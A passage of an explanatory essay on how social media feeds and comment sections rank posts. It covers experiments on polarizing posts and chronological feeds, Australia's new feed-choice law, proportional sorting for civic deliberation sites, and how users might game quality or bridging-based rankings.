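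The experiment measured attitudes and time spent, so it can't show whether people saw or wrote better comments. A feed could make its readers less hostile to the other party while showing them mostly friendly posts with little substance. The published results also don't cover the toxicity of what participants wrote, which the researchers plan to report separately. As in most experiments of this kind, people writing posts had little reason to adapt to the new ranking.

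### A shorter experiment with hostile posts

A shorter experiment on X made a narrower change to feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to check each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

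The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. After three days with normal feeds, one group had polarizing posts moved far down their feeds, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. Another group saw about 23% more of them. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. The fact that feelings moved in opposite directions is good evidence that the posts caused the difference. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer polarizing posts could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

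Seeing fewer of these posts also reduced the anger participants reported in questions inside the feed by 5 points out of 100, and sadness by almost 4. The difference in emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Neither change to the feed had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, and 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

Piccardi's 2.1 points is the change in people's warmth towards the other party. Stray, Baker and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar, but it is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and part of it came from cooler feelings towards their own.

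Warmth towards opponents therefore rose by less than 1.5 points in the longer experiment, so the difference between the two results is larger than it looks. This isn't surprising, since Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the most hostile posts and recruited only people whose feeds contained some politics.

### Surveys and other non-engagement signals

A platform can also rank by predicted survey answers, though the predictions may correlate with the real answers at only about 0.2.

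Whether such a weak signal is worth using depends on how much harm ranking by votes does. Suppose the survey answers measure quality perfectly and the prediction errors are unrelated to provocation. In the model of 1,000 posts, adding the predictions to the votes in the best proportion would raise the top post's expected quality from 1.62 to only 1.69. But if provocation is as harmful as quality is valuable, ranking by the predictions alone would give a net value of 0.65, compared with −1.19 for ranking by votes.

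Cunningham and colleagues collected long-term results from Facebook and YouTube that give companies a commercial reason to use such signals. On both platforms, giving quality more weight in ranking reduced use at first but increased it later. Companies may be more willing to disclose changes that worked, so we can't assume that quality signals usually increase use in the long run.

### Taking the ranking away

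A chronological feed needs no definition of quality. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and some of their opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

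The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after they switched to chronological order. Turning off a ranking therefore doesn't undo its past influence on whom people follow.

Australia is about to give users more control over their feeds. Its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026 (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The government's plan requires platforms to notify users and let them choose whether their default feed shows recommended posts or posts from accounts they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*).

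The Australian government's plan is weaker than making chronological feeds the default, which a campaign by the organisation Teach Us Consent had asked for (Angus and Nagappa, *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*). Under the plan, the user's choice determines which accounts supply the posts but leaves open how a platform orders them (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). The minister still has to write the detailed rules, and the government has announced a 12-month transition.

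The order of posts could matter a lot even in a feed limited to accounts that users follow. Epstein and colleagues studied only posts from such accounts when they found the mismatch between users' values and X's feed. If a platform ranked a "following" feed by predicted replies, users might avoid strangers' posts but still see their friends' most argumentative posts first.

The law does address a weakness in Europe's earlier rules. According to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*, Europeans already have a right to turn off personalised feeds, but platforms don't have to tell them about it. Since most people never change a default, a prompt will probably have more effect than a setting they have to find in a menu.

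Chronological order is also biased towards people who post often or happen to post when others are online, and it doesn't rank good comments above spam. On a busy site, a careful comment may drop out of view within minutes.

### Equal chances of being heard

Cities and political parties run websites where residents propose policies and approve each other's ideas, so unfair exposure there can affect public decisions. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, looked at 19 projects on such platforms and found a median of 628 proposals per project and a maximum of 18,859, so nobody can read them all. They also examined eight of the platforms, most of which gave no explicit reason for their choice of sorting method.

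Janssens and Van De Putte argue that a larger group should have more influence in a vote, but that during deliberation a minority should be heard just as well as a majority, because citizens have to know about an objection before they can take it seriously. Decisions are also more legitimate if everyone affected had a fair chance to raise concerns.

Sorting by approvals can violate this even if every voter is sincere. Suppose 60 residents each approve the same 20 proposals for parks, and 40 residents each approve 10 proposals for buses. The first 20 places all go to parks, although two fifths of the residents wanted something else.

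A proportional method can prevent this by reducing the weight of voters whose choices are already listed. For example, a resident's approvals might count fully at first, for a half once one of their choices is listed, and for a third once two are. A park proposal with 60 points goes first. The remaining park proposals then drop to 30 points each, so a bus proposal with 40 goes second. After ten places, the list has six park proposals and four bus proposals.

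The platform LiquidFeedback uses a more elaborate proportional method. But proportional lists still give small groups few places, and Janssens and Van De Putte consider a variety of viewpoints more important than proportionality at this stage. They also recommend accounting for how many people have viewed a proposal, so that a site doesn't rank it low for lack of approvals before enough people have seen it.

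Random order gives every proposal the same chance of being read, and two of the eight platforms use it by default. But if 100 residents each read 20 random proposals out of 628, about 25 proposals will have no readers and about 25 others will have seven or more. Residents also can't move a good proposal up the list by approving it, and they may lose interest if most of what they see is poor.

These arguments apply less strongly to ordinary comment sections. A newspaper doesn't owe every commenter an equal audience, and someone looking for a fix to a computer problem wants the answer that works. But a site that presents its top comments as public opinion has some of the same obligations, because readers will assume that a view missing from those comments is rare.

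### Who chooses

Developers, users or the organisation that runs a site can choose its sorting method. Six of the eight deliberation platforms let users change it. This respects different tastes and would let a reader who wants jokes use the same forum as one who wants evidence.

Individual choice works less well when one person's feed affects other people. Someone who enjoys insults may choose a ranking full of them, reply in kind and make the site worse for those who chose differently. Users also can't express most preferences with an on-off switch, such as wanting recommendations from strangers but no political arguments. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, one expert argues that limits on what the algorithms optimise would matter far more than an opt-out button.

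Such limits would require a political decision about what the systems may optimise for. Australia's opposition leader has called the new law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it. That objection covers more than the feed rules, but a legally required quality classifier would strengthen it, because officials would then influence which opinions count as constructive.

Leaving the decision to companies has similar dangers. Most of Piccardi's participants didn't notice a change that affected how they felt about supporters of the opposing party. A company could use the same technique to make people dislike one party more, and its users probably wouldn't notice that either. Publishing the ranking objective and letting outside researchers test its effects would make such manipulation harder to hide.

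### How people would game a new objective

Any signal that decides who gets attention will attract people who want to manipulate it. On a platform that sorts by date, people can resubmit the same proposal every few days or wait to post until just before the deadline. Random order removes the reason to time a post, but people still have a reason to submit the same idea repeatedly.

A ranking based on a classifier promotes whatever the classifier has learned to associate with quality. Stray, Baker and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. If they had used it on a whole platform, commenters would have had a reason to write longer comments without adding nuance.

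Bridging is harder to manipulate through the number of votes alone. In the Community Notes example, a thousand more "helpful" ratings from left-leaning accounts would leave note A's intercept at 0.1. But 20 such ratings from accounts that the model classifies as right-leaning would raise it to 0.43, enough for publication. The owners of those accounts would first have to rate other notes as right-leaning users do. That makes an attack slower and more laborious, but a determined group could prepare the accounts months before it needed them.
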